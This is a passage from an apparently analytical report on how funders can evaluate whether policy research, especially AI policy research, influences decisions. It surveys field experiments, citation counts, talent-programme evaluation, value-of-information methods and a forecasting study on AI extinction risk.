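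Choosing case studies from apparent successes also makes some reports look influential when they were not. Suppose each of 50 reports recommends a measure that has a 10% chance of becoming law regardless of what anyone writes. About five of the reports will precede a matching law by chance, and an annual report will feature those five. An evaluator who studies one of them should start from a lower probability of influence than the grantee would suggest.

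The same problem affects lessons about method. Toomey and colleagues cite interviews with 40 British academics whose impact case studies had scored highly in the national research assessment. None of them described a simple path from finishing the research to looking for people who might use it. The interviews don't show how many other academics worked the same way and had no effect.

Evaluating every project in a programme is a better approach. Jensen, Noles and colleagues tried this in *How can a research program influence public policy?* (2025), which covers ten years of work by Scotland's Centre of Expertise for Waters, a government-funded body that commissions research for public agencies. An agency requests a project, the centre decides whether to accept it, and officials sit on a steering group while the researchers work.

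The evaluators interviewed 18 of the centre's managers, advisers and researchers and six outside partners, held two workshops, and sent a survey to researchers, partners and beneficiaries from 60 projects. The 84 people who replied covered 34 of the projects, and at least one respondent knew of an impact for 23 of those (68%). The share across all 60 projects would be 38% if none of the 26 missing projects had an impact and 82% if all of them did.

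Many of the impacts were modest. Respondents mentioned better practice or capacity more often than government policy. Among those who gave details about practice or capacity, 89% chose improved understanding of a problem and 41% chose a change in an organisation's methods. Gradient's training sessions might score well on a survey like this even if they changed nobody's decisions.

Jensen and colleagues also asked what had helped or hindered. Respondents most often credited the centre's project managers, who kept researchers and officials working on the same question. Narrow requests from agencies were the most likely to have an effect, but they rarely lead to papers in leading journals, and researchers sometimes drifted towards topics that would. One official said of such projects that "if it goes too far off the brief, we can't use it". Longer projects with larger budgets seemed to achieve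 more, but agencies may give the most money to questions they already intend to act on, so this may not be a reason to make every project larger.

Jensen and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's weaknesses. They relied on self-reports and did not check them against changes in policy. People with good experiences were probably more likely to reply. The centre commissioned the evaluation, one of its staff co-wrote it, and two other authors have run organisations that sell training in research impact.

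The evaluation also did not estimate what the agencies would have done without the centre. They might have commissioned the same work elsewhere, only more slowly, since part of the centre's appeal was that it could deliver before the agencies had to decide. The requests the centre turned down would make a useful comparison. If agencies changed their rules almost as often after a refusal as after a completed project, the centre's counterfactual impact would be small.

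AI policy funders could copy the basic design by asking about every grant, including those nobody remembers. They should expect a lower success rate than the Scottish centre's, because many think-tank reports have no official waiting for the answer.

### Influence that leaves no public record

Surveys and document searches both miss some influence. Officials may not want to admit that an outsider wrote a clause they adopted, and advisers who boast about private conversations may lose access. Toomey and colleagues suggest that in some settings private, informal work with legislators matters more than a citation in an official document. They also cite research suggesting that impact can become harder to demonstrate as it grows, because small, immediate effects are the easiest to document.

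Finding no public trace of a report's influence is weak evidence that it had none if influential reports often leave no trace. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a report mattered. If the chance of finding no trace is 70% for a report that mattered and 90% for one that did not, finding nothing should lower the evaluator's estimate only to about 16%.

A funder who accepts this argument too readily cannot tell a discreet adviser from an ineffective one. An independent evaluator can speak to officials in confidence, including some the grantee did not suggest. Grantees can also record their advice before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose a group gives the evaluator a dated note in March saying it has urged the ministry to exempt companies from fines for faults they report within 48 hours. If the bill appears in June with exactly that exemption, the match is strong evidence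 of influence, and nobody has had to reveal the conversation publicly. The evaluator would still need to ask the ministry whether someone else had suggested the 48 hours first.

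## Field experiments and citation counts

An evaluator who reconstructs a single decision has to imagine what officials would have done without the research. In a randomised trial, researchers choose by lottery which officials receive the research, and can observe what the others do without it. The two groups differ only by chance at the start, so a large later difference between them probably comes from the research.

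Trials suit the steps in a theory of change that many officials go through within a year or two, such as reading a brief, believing it or acting on it. They can't measure whether an adopted rule reduces catastrophes. Suppose each country has a 1% chance of an AI disaster over ten years and a reporting rule halves it. A trial would need about 4,700 countries in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. There are only about 200 countries, and a disaster in one without the rule could spread to those that have it.

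### Whether officials read research

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested outreach on AI policy by working with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators in late 2021. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information, and the control emails only introduced the think tank. An office counted as engaged if somebody clicked on a link or signed up for a webinar. Expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, and Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective.

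These are relative increases. For example, if 5% of control offices engaged, a 28% increase would raise that to 6.4%, or 14 more offices per thousand. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also engaged more. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, call this a dilemma, because the legislatures with the least access to information arguably need it most.

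A click shows very little about what an official does next. Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, looked at what legislators wrote in public. During the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, they sent up to 75 emails with short research summaries to 3,034 state legislators on health committees and to their staff, while 1,016 other legislators received none. The recipients published 24% more social media posts about COVID-19 that contained research language. Posts with technical terms rose by 67%, but posts about producing or sharing new knowledge fell by 31%. The trial did not measure whether the emails changed how legislators voted.

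### Whether they believe it, and how much

Someone who weighs evidence well will move further towards a precise study than towards an imprecise one. In the simplest model, the new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and the study's result, and the weight on the study is

*k* = *v*₀ ÷ (*v*₀ + *v*ₛ),

where *v*₀ is the variance (a measure of uncertainty) of the old estimate and *v*ₛ is the variance of the study's result. Suppose an official expects a reporting rule to cut accidents by 10%, with a variance of 25, and then reads a study that found a cut of 20%. If the study's variance is also 25, *k* is 0.5 and the new estimate should be 15%. If the study was small and its variance is 100, *k* is 0.2 and the new estimate should be 12%.

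Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, ran this kind of test with officials, aid agency staff and researchers, mostly at workshops of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants estimated how likely various effects of a programme were, saw results whose size and precision varied at random, and then estimated again. They changed their estimates more in response to good news than bad, and gave too little weight to precision. Together, these biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than a perfect updater would, with a range of uncertainty 31% too narrow. They did better when they saw sample sizes instead of confidence intervals.

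Brazilian officials made a similar mistake about precision. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues offered 764 of them, mostly mayors, the results of studies on early childhood programmes. A study from Colombia had about 11 times as many participants as one from Jamaica. By the formula above, it deserved about 11 times as much weight relative to the officials' earlier beliefs, but they gave it only 1.8 times as much. About a quarter of the officials did not change their estimates at all. Unlike Vivalt and Coville, Hjort and colleagues found little sign that officials favoured good news, though their estimates on this point were imprecise.

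Officials also have trouble adjusting how much they value a programme to the size of its effect. In 2021, 192 employees of 22 American federal agencies stated the most they would pay for hypothetical programmes. When a programme's impact doubled, their valuation rose by only 33%, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*. An official who would pay $1 million to prevent 100 accidents would thus pay about $1.33 million to prevent 200. Toma and Bell, who designed the experiment, also tested two aids, as they report in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (2022). One showed two programmes side by side, and the other converted the total cost into an annual cost per person affected. Each aid added about 20 percentage points to the 33%. Policy briefs could easily include both.

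The most recent of these experiments suggests that rigour does little to persuade officials. Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, showed 1,713 American local government employees pairs of invented programme evaluations and asked which programmes they would recommend. Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Replacing a focus group with a randomised experiment added only 2.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Favourable political conditions added 8.9 points over unfavourable ones. Only 0.7% of the people emailed took part, and the choices were hypothetical. Still, the result should worry funders of careful research, because officials also judged studies with large effects to be more rigorous when nothing else differed.

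In a similar choice experiment, *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and KC, 2024) found that officials would accept a programme whose effect on school enrolment was 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended it.

### Whether they adopt it

Hjort and colleagues also tested whether learning about research leads officials to change policy. At a convention for newly elected Brazilian mayors in 2016, they invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session where a local presenter described studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Surveyors who didn't know which mayors had been invited telephoned the town halls 15 to 24 months later.

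In the control group, 31.7% of towns used reminders, and attending the session raised that chance by 10.3 percentage points. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, so an invitation raised the chance by only about 3.9 points (0.379 × 10.3), or one more town sending reminders for about every 26 mayors invited. Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that a bare recommendation, without evidence, would have worked as well.

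American cities often failed to adopt measures they had tested. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that helps governments redesign letters and emails. The cities adopted the new version in 27% of cases. The table shows how the rate varied.

| Type of trial | Share adopted |
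|---|---|
| New version did worse | 25% |
| New version did better, but perhaps by chance | 25% |
| New version clearly did better | 30% |
| City already sent a letter or email of this kind | 67% (14 of 21) |
| City created the letter or email for the trial | 12% (6 of 52) |

Cities were more likely to adopt a change to a letter they already sent every month, because they only had to change the words, than to keep sending a new one, which they usually stopped doing after the trial. City staff who had not adopted a successful version said they most needed their leaders to make it a priority, and they rated stronger evidence among the least helpful things. The cities did not randomly choose which letters would be new, so the comparison between new and existing letters is weaker evidence than the trials themselves, but the gap remained when DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials within the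 same city.

They had also asked academics and staff of such units to forecast the results. The forecasters came close on the overall rate, guessing 32% on average, but they expected existing letters to add only 11 percentage points, when the actual figure was 55. Specialists may therefore give a funder the wrong reason why good research goes unused, even if they estimate the overall rate well.

For the incident-reporting rule, the finding favours countries that already require companies to report cyberattacks. Drafters there could add AI incidents to an existing form, and a regulator would already have staff to read the reports.

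### A trial in the US Congress

An experiment in Congress is a closer comparison for AI lawmaking than one in a city's billing department. In 2019, Crowley, Scott and colleagues randomly assigned 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers to treatment or control groups (*Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*). Trained staff asked the treatment offices what they needed to know about child and family policy, then arranged meetings with small teams of suitable researchers. The control offices received publicly available research materials.

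Over six months, 23% more treated offices than control offices introduced a child or family bill containing research language, and 21% fewer introduced one without it. The two groups were about equally likely to introduce any child or family bill. Treated offices also valued research 7% more for understanding issues, but no more for direct use in developing policy.

The change in the bills is stronger evidence than a survey because it is real behaviour. However, Crowley and colleagues counted a call for new studies as research language, so a bill that only ordered a report would qualify. They did not measure whether the bills were better, and most bills introduced in Congress never become law.

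### From tax letters to AI law

A Brazilian mayor can order reminder letters on their own authority and at little cost, and no industry lobbies against them. An incident-reporting rule needs a minister, a majority in the legislature and money for a regulator, and AI developers may oppose it. The mayors also heard about the letters from their own association, which they trusted. Earlier studies cited by Scott and colleagues found that state legislators trust university research more than think tank research, and think tanks write much of the research on AI policy.

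The presenter could also tell the mayors that reminder letters raise tax revenue by about 12%. Nobody can give a legislator a similar figure for AI incident reporting, although effect size influenced officials in the 2026 experiment more than anything else.

Party politics may weaken the results further. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, report that Republican and Democratic state legislators responded differently to the same kinds of research material. Schiff (2025), in *How new issues become polarized*, notes that American AI policymaking looked bipartisan at first and asks whether that will last. He and his coauthor, also named Schiff, sent their emails a year before ChatGPT's release, when legislators had heard much less about AI.

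In the theory of change for the reporting rule, the draft had a 0.1 chance of causing adoption once it reached the drafters. The session had almost exactly that effect on the mayors who attended, but for a policy that was far easier to adopt, so 0.1 is probably too high for a contested rule. Lowering it to 0.03 would cut the chance that the whole chain succeeds from 0.02 to 0.006. A higher figure would be reasonable if the ministry had asked for the draft, because a finished text helps drafters with a deadline more than a 45-minute talk helps a mayor.

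It would be hard to test directly whether policy research affects which laws pass. If researchers briefed legislators in 25 randomly chosen American states, and a fifth of the other 25 passed a reporting rule, the trial could reliably detect an effect only if about 55% of the briefed states passed one. Trials on thousands of individual legislators can show who reads a brief and who sponsors a bill, but there are too few legislatures for a trial to show much about which laws pass.

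### What a citation count can add

Citation data are much cheaper than trials. Databases such as Overton collect documents from governments, international bodies and think tanks and match their references to research papers, so a funder can quickly see which policy documents mention a grantee's work.

A citation shows that a document's writers knew about the paper and found it worth mentioning. They may have used it to make a decision or to defend one they had already made. Research can also change how officials think about a problem without being cited. Rutgers (2026) lists this indirect use as more common in public policymaking than direct use, so a citation count will miss much of research's influence.

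The total also combines citations from very different documents. Suppose one paper has 30 citations, 27 of them from other think tanks, and another has two, one of them in the ministry's official assessment of a reporting bill. There is better evidence that the second paper influenced the bill. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Crowley and Scott, 2023) similarly found that the kind of research term used in legislation matters, as well as whether one appears. An evaluator can learn more from a bill that names a randomised trial than from one that mentions "research".

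Papers on a fashionable topic attract citations regardless of their quality. If the average AI policy paper from 2024 has four policy citations and a grantee's papers average five, the grantee's papers are only one citation above average, and that difference may be due to the grantee's fame.

An institute could remove the effect of fame by choosing at random which of its papers to brief officials on, such as 20 of the 40 it publishes in a year. If government documents later cite the briefed papers three times on average and the others twice, the briefings added one citation per paper. This would measure the effect of outreach but not the value of the research itself. The trial in Congress is a reason to treat even that gain cautiously, since the treated offices wrote more research language into their bills but did not value direct use of research any more highly.

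### Talent programmes without a comparison group

Funders also pay to train people who may later advise governments, and the effect of this training is easier to test because programmes have many applicants. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), the evaluator Laura Thomas-Walters audited 17 training programmes, including research fellowships such as MATS and policy fellowships such as Horizon and Talos. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey their results relied on, and only one published a full cost per outcome. She estimates that funders have put at least $70 million into such programmes.

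Some evidence about these programmes may be unpublished. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated his programme in detail several times without releasing the results. He also cited an alumni survey in which 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. But fewer than half of alumni answered the survey that Thomas-Walters examined, and 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Alumni that motivated might well have entered the field without MATS.

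The easiest remedy is to compare applicants who narrowly missed selection with those who were narrowly accepted, which would also suit GovAI's fellowships. Programmes already have the application records, and public profiles often show what people were doing 18 months later. With enough applicants, programmes could use a *regression discontinuity* design, which tests whether the outcome jumps at the cutoff score. They would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the data, and they should choose the outcome measure before looking at the results.

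A lottery would be more convincing. A policy fellowship with 40 places could admit its 15 strongest applicants outright and draw the other 25 at random from the next 50. Reviewers' rankings are least reliable among such similar candidates. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who later reassessed 60 junior researchers and found the ratings had shifted with a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. A gap of half a point between two applicants therefore means little.

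Kidd objects that mentors at MATS volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and that even slightly worse choices could be harmful if advanced AI is only a few years away. The objection is weaker for programmes whose staff choose the fellows, and a lottery among nearly equal applicants should lower quality only slightly.

One cohort would be too small to give a reliable result. Suppose 60% of lottery winners and 45% of losers have AI policy jobs 18 months later. With 25 people in each group, the margin of error on that 15-point difference would be about 27 points. A programme would need about 170 people in each group, or seven such cohorts, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so several fellowships would have to pool their results. Checking what all 340 people had done would take 170 hours at half an hour each.

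A lottery near the cutoff measures a programme's effect on the last people admitted, who are the people extra funding would bring in. The strongest fellows may account for most of the programme's total value, so a poor result would be a reason against expanding it but not for closing it.

The result could change the estimated cost per placement considerably. If a place costs $40,000 and 60% of fellows get policy jobs, the programme appears to pay about $67,000 for each person placed. If 45% of fellows would have found such jobs anyway, it pays about $267,000 for each additional person. And if half of those additional people took jobs that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled, the cost per person added to the field is about $533,000. An evaluator can't learn that last proportion from a lottery among applicants, and would have to ask employers whom they would have hired instead.

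## Value of information: when research is worth buying

A lottery among fellowship applicants would take up a funder's staff time and require several years of waiting. It is worth running only if some possible result would change how the funder spends money. Economists call the expected gain from learning something before deciding the *value of information*. They calculate it by comparing the best choice available now with the choices one would make after learning more.

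Kuwayama and Aldy (2022), in *Value of Science 203*, use the example of a farmer whose crop is worth $50,000. She can harvest everything today for $10,000 and keep $40,000. Spreading the work over two days costs half as much, and she keeps $45,000 if tomorrow is dry but only $22,500 if heavy rain stops the second day's harvest. If she puts the chance of rain at about 22%, both plans are worth $40,000 on average, and a perfect forecast is worth about $3,900 to her. If she puts it at 5%, she would spread the work even without a forecast, and the forecast is worth only $875. If she is certain of rain or of a dry day, the forecast is worth nothing to her, even if she is wrong.

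A value-of-information calculation depends on the decision-maker's beliefs. A funder who is sure that a policy is beneficial will assign no value to a study of its possible harms, even if that certainty is unjustified.

### Pricing information about one grant

The $1 million grant from the start of the report could do 100 units of good, have no effect, or do 100 units of harm. If the funding bar is $50,000 per unit of good, the same money would do 20 units of good elsewhere, so the funder should subtract 20 units from each outcome.

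| Outcome | Probability | Net benefit of making the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 40% | +80 |
| Nothing | 40% | −20 |
| Harm | 20% | −120 |

The average is 0.4 × 80 − 0.4 × 20 − 0.2 × 120 = 0. A funder who decides now gets 0 net units on average, with or without the grant.

If the funder could learn the outcome in advance, it would make the grant only in the good case. That is worth 0.4 × 80 = 32 units, or $1.6 million at the bar. This exceeds the cost of the grant because a success produces 100 units, which would cost $5 million elsewhere.

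This is the *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI). Rothery, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Value of Information Analytical Methods*, define it for any decision. Let U(*d*, θ) be the good that decision *d* does if the unknown facts turn out to be θ. Then

EVPI = E[ max U(*d*, θ) ] − max E[ U(*d*, θ) ],

where E is the average over everything the decision-maker thinks possible, and max picks the best decision. In the first term the funder learns the facts and then chooses. In the second it has to choose on the averages alone. For the grant, the two terms are 32 and 0. No study of this grant can be worth more than $1.6 million, so a funder can reject any that costs more. A cheaper study may still be a bad purchase, because no real study removes all doubt.

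Funders can also price information about one unknown at a time. Let the grant have a 60% chance of getting a policy adopted, and let an adopted policy have a two-in-three chance of doing good and a one-in-three chance of doing harm. These figures give the same 40%, 40% and 20% as before. The *expected value of partial perfect information* (EVPPI) is the gain from learning one unknown, θ₁, while the others stay uncertain:

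EVPPI = E[ max E( U(*d*, θ) given θ₁ ) ] − max E[ U(*d*, θ) ].

If the funder learns that the policy would do good, the grant is worth 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 20 = 40 net units. If it learns that the policy would do harm, it keeps its money. Learning whether the policy would do good or harm is therefore worth ⅔ × 40 ≈ 26.7 units, or about $1.33 million. Learning only whether the grant would get the policy adopted is worth 0.6 × (⅔ × 80 − ⅓ × 120) = 8 units, or $400,000.

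Adoption is the more uncertain of the two, at 60 to 40 against 67 to 33, but knowing it is worth less than a third as much as knowing the other. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that the most uncertain unknown is not always the one most worth studying, because an answer is valuable only if it could change the decision. It also warns against adding such values together, which here would give 34.7 units, more than the 32 that complete knowledge is worth.

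Case studies, field experiments and citation counts mostly deal with whether research gets policies adopted. For a grant like this one, a funder would gain more from research on whether the policy does any good.

Real studies give imperfect answers. Assume that a study of the grant returns a favourable result in 80% of the good cases and in 20% of the others, and that the funder makes the grant only after a favourable result. It gains

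0.4 × 0.8 × 80 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 120 = 19.2 units,

or $960,000. This is the *expected value of sample information* (EVSI), and its formula replaces the unknown θ₁ with the data *X* that the study would produce:

EVSI = E[ max E( U(*d*, θ) given *X* ) ] − max E[ U(*d*, θ) ].

If the study costs $200,000, the net gain is $760,000. The funder should compare several designs, since a study half as large may cost half as much and be only slightly less accurate.

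These results all depend on the funder listing its doubts honestly. If it had left out the chance of harm and treated the grant as 40% good and 60% nothing, deciding now would be worth 20 net units and perfect information would add only 12 more, worth $600,000 instead of $1.6 million. Fenwick and colleagues advise analysts to give a wide range to any quantity they know little about, because giving no range is the same as claiming to know the value exactly. That advice helps only if people can agree on a range, and they often cannot under deep uncertainty.

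### What health researchers do with the method

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed the method for business decisions, and health economists adapted it to choose which medical studies to fund. Information about treatments is useful each time a doctor chooses one, so analysts multiply the value per patient by the number of patients. In an example from Fenwick and colleagues, perfect information about three treatments would add an average of 2 units of health per patient. For 100 patients a year over five years, with later benefits discounted, the total is 943 units. If each unit is valued at $50,000, a trial could be worth up to $47 million.

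In *Rapid assessment of the need for evidence*, Glynn, Gc and colleagues designed a faster version of value-of-information analysis for people writing funding applications, who seldom have time to build a full model. They tried it on a proposed British trial of early, patient-directed exercise after shoulder surgery. A pilot study had found that the exercises improved scores on a 100-point scale of pain and disability by 5.5 points, but the estimate was so uncertain that there was a 22% chance that they made patients worse. If the 9,000 people who have the operation each year were all given the exercises on that evidence, the expected loss would total 8,584 points a year compared with always knowing the better option.

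Over 20 years, with discounting, the loss is 123,467 points. The trial would take 4.5 years to report, and patients would get no benefit from it during that time, so its greatest possible value is 87,727 points. At £1.8 million, the trial would cost at least £21 for each point it saved. The National Institute for Health and Care Research, a British government funder, accepted the application containing this analysis, but nobody has shown that the analysis influenced the decision.

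Analysts can also use the method to decide how large a study should be. *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective* compares 24 designs for a trial of an online programme to help people keep weight off. The designs differ in sample size, follow-up period and entry rules. The paper cites earlier work in which trials that collected more data were worth more, but often with diminishing returns.

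Formal value-of-information calculations are still rare in health. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, wrote that funders mostly set research priorities by consensus among experts and other interested parties. In 2020, Fenwick and colleagues found that the method was still rarely used in real decisions and blamed its reputation for complexity, the computing time and a shortage of trained analysts. AI policy funders face a harder problem. A hospital treats thousands of similar patients and can measure their pain, and the shoulder researchers had a pilot study, but an AI policy funder usually has a single bill to consider, no pilot and no agreed unit of benefit.

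### Finding the questions that would change a forecast

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, applies a related idea to AI risk. It looks for events in the coming decades that would be most informative about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

They interviewed 21 specialists in AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the chance of extinction, then named events that would raise that estimate a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening by a given date, such as 2030. The interviewer repeated this for two later dates. The result is a *conditional tree*, a diagram that branches on whether each event happens and shows the new estimate at the end of each branch. Interviewees could win $1,000 if one of their ideas became one of the most valuable questions.

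The institute's staff turned the answers into 75 questions with exact rules for settling them. Eight highly accurate forecasters spent about a minute on each, then about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. Seven or eight of them then rated 13 questions from the interviews and, for comparison, ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold.

The score for a question depends on how likely the event is and how far it would move the forecaster's estimate of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues measured the move with the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For an estimate that goes from *p* to *q*, it is

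KL = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)].

They averaged this over the two possible answers, weighted by the forecaster's probability for each. They then divided the result by the *entropy* of the original estimate, −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which is what the forecaster would expect to gain from learning the final answer. The score ranges from 0%, if answering the question would give no information about extinction, to 100%, if it would remove all uncertainty about it.

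One rater put the chance of extinction at 0.1%. The rater saw a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, homes or jobs, and would raise the estimate of extinction to 10% if that happened. If it did not, the estimate should fall to about 0.05%. The two divergences are 0.367 and 0.00015, so the expected divergence is

0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015 ≈ 0.0020.

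The entropy of a 0.1% estimate is about 0.0079, and the question scores 25%. The average across all raters was much lower:

| Question | Origin | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI unintentionally kill over a million people by 2050, with an ineffective global response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Will AI shut large numbers of people out of money, voting, movement, housing or jobs by 2030? | Interviews | 3.55% |
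| Will OpenAI announce by mid-2027 that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence? | Platforms | 0.28% |
| Will an AI pass a demanding version of the Turing test before 2030? | Platforms | 0.27% |

Among questions that will resolve by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as the popular ones, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.025). For later questions the ratio was eleven, but chance could more easily explain it (*p* = 0.10). Even so, the interview questions for 2030 averaged only 1.2%, so answering a typical one would remove only about 1% of the uncertainty.

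The 3.55% in the table comes mostly from one rater, who scored the question at 25%. The other seven must have averaged about 0.5%. No question scored significantly higher than any other after correcting for the number of comparisons. The eight raters had helped choose the shortlist from the 75, which favours the interview questions, and the writers of the popular questions had not been trying to predict extinction. Raters often struggled with the task and at first gave estimates that contradicted each other.

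All eight raters also thought AI was unlikely to cause extinction, estimating the probability at 0.25% on average. McCaslin and colleagues asked some of the same questions of 11 more worried specialists, whose average estimate was 16.8%. The most informative question for these specialists was whether, by 2070, there will still be no highly capable AI system that passes alignment tests. It scored 14.7% with them and 0.37% with the superforecasters. As with the farmer's forecast, the value of the answer depends on what a person already believes.

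### When a belief moves and the decision does not

The institute calls its score "value of information", but the score and the $960,000 above measure different things. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* distinguishes two uses of the term, one for estimating a quantity more precisely and one for choosing between policies. A more precise estimate helps a funder only if it could change their choice.

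Suppose a weaker study of the same grant gives a favourable result in 60% of the good cases and 40% of the others. The funder could also use this study on a second grant, which has a 40% chance of success, a 55% chance of doing nothing and only a 5% chance of harm. Making the second grant without a study is worth 15 net units.

| | 20% chance of harm | 5% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success before the study | 40% | 40% |
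| Chance after a favourable result | 50% | 50% |
| Chance after an unfavourable result | 31% | 31% |
| Share of uncertainty about success removed | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Net units from funding after an unfavourable result | −12 | +5 |
| Value of the study to the funder | $320,000 | $0 |

The funder learns the same amount about the chance of success from the study in both columns, and the study would get the same score on the institute's measure. But the funder would make the safer grant even after bad news, so the study is worthless in that case. The funder would turn down the riskier grant after bad news, avoiding an average loss of 12 units.

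Questions about AI risk can have the same problem. A funder that raises its estimate of extinction risk from 1% to 3% after an alarming event may already be spending all it can on safety, in which case it would do nothing new. Before paying for an answer, a funder could write down what it would do after each possible result. If the plans are the same, it should spend the money elsewhere.

### Does forecasting deserve its funding?

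In 2026 a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold urged effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, to stop funding forecasting. The critic estimated that they had spent nearly $100 million on it, much of that on platforms, tools and research, and argued that it had not led to better decisions. Charities, by contrast, could point to lives saved from malaria or hens freed from cages, and AI policy groups could point to laws. The critic thought forecasting had survived because it is an enjoyable game that feels like useful work, and argued that a funder making risky grants in search of a few large successes should stop when the successes do not come.

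Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive and a co-author of the conditional-trees study, agreed with many of these criticisms and admitted that forecasting had fallen far short of his hopes. But he argued that much of its influence was confidential. He said his institute had informed AI companies' policies on safeguards for more capable models and had advised senior American national security officials. He also listed citations in newspapers and major reports such as the International AI Safety Report. He thought forecasting should be compared with think tanks, whose benefits are just as hard to measure, and expected AI to cut the cost of good forecasts by a factor of more than 100.

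Most of Rosenberg's public examples show that forecasts reached decision-makers, which is evidence about beliefs, but one describes a decision. Coefficient Giving invited proposals for better tests of AI models. According to Rosenberg, it told the institute that the 2022 forecasting tournament had played a part, because participants expected AI to master most existing tests within a few years and did not think that scores on those tests would settle their disagreements about AI's effects. The value-of-information calculation requires this kind of example, in which a named decision-maker did something different after seeing a forecast. However, this is only one case, reported by the organisation that benefits from it, and Coefficient Giving might have issued the invitation anyway.

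A reader also objected that Rosenberg had assumed the influence was good. Forecasts can mislead, and the tournament's participants badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. If superforecasters wrongly thought catastrophe unlikely and an AI company relaxed its safeguards as a result, the forecasts would have done harm. The calculation misses this danger when a funder trusts a source too much.

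A former British Treasury official who now runs the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, complained instead that officials often do not know which risks to look at, and want help finding the right question more than they want a probability. He thought numbers were mainly useful for showing that two people in the same room hold estimates 40 points apart. By this argument, conditional trees meet a real need, although the institute applied them to extinction by 2100, a question few ministries have to answer.

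Another participant in the debate suggested estimating how much of an organisation's spending takes forecasts into account, and how much the forecasts change it. If forecasting costs funders $20 million a year and informs $1 billion of spending, it pays for itself if that spending does 2% more good as a result. If only a tenth of the money responds to forecasts, that tenth has to do 20% more good. Neither side had public figures for either quantity.

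The critic is right that the public record does not justify $100 million, but many think tanks would also do poorly on the same test, so a funder who applies it to forecasters should apply it to them too. The case for more money is strongest for forecasts that a decision-maker has requested, such as how much DNA-synthesis screening would lower the risk of an epidemic, and weaker for another general platform, which no decision-maker has requested.

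### Delay, closing windows and other people's decisions

The calculation for the $960,000 study of the riskier grant assumes that the result arrives before the decision and that the funder acts on it at once. *Making Drug Approval Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* acknowledges that its calculations make the same assumption, although making and carrying out a decision take time.

The shoulder trial's results would have been useful for 20 years, and the 4.5 years it took to run used up 29% of their possible value. Evidence on AI goes out of date faster. If a finding about what current models can do will matter for two years from today and the study takes 18 months, only a quarter of its useful life remains when it comes out.

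A policy window can also close before a study is finished. The bill team may finish its draft in spring, and after that no finding will change the text for years. If there is a 50% chance that the window will still be open when the study is finished, the study of the riskier grant is worth $480,000 instead of $960,000.

Waiting also risks losing the safer grant, which is worth 15 net units without any study. The stronger study would raise this to 22.2 units if the grant were still available. The funder should therefore wait only if the chance that the grant will remain available is more than 15 ÷ 22.2, or about 68%. The price of the study raises this threshold further.

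Health agencies have found compromises that funders could copy. Fenwick and colleagues describe how an agency can pay for a new treatment only for patients in a study, or approve it for everyone while the research continues. The first option suits treatments that need large, unrecoverable investments, such as equipment. A funder could likewise pay for three months of drafting and release the rest of the grant after a review, as long as the group can keep its staff in the meantime.

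Someone other than the funder often makes the decision. A ministry might be deciding whether to adopt a rule with the same odds and net benefits as the riskier grant. If it follows the study one time in four, and otherwise does what it would have done anyway, the study is worth $240,000.

This share should be measured as the difference between the adoption rate after a favourable result and the rate after an unfavourable one. Counting how often officials adopt what researchers recommend would overstate it. In the study by DellaVigna and colleagues, American cities adopted about one in four of the letters and emails they had tested, but the rate was only 5 percentage points higher for those that clearly did better than for those that did worse. If a ministry responded as weakly, the study would be worth 0.05 × $960,000 = $48,000. It would be worth nothing if the official would pass the rule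 either way and wanted the study only to defend it.

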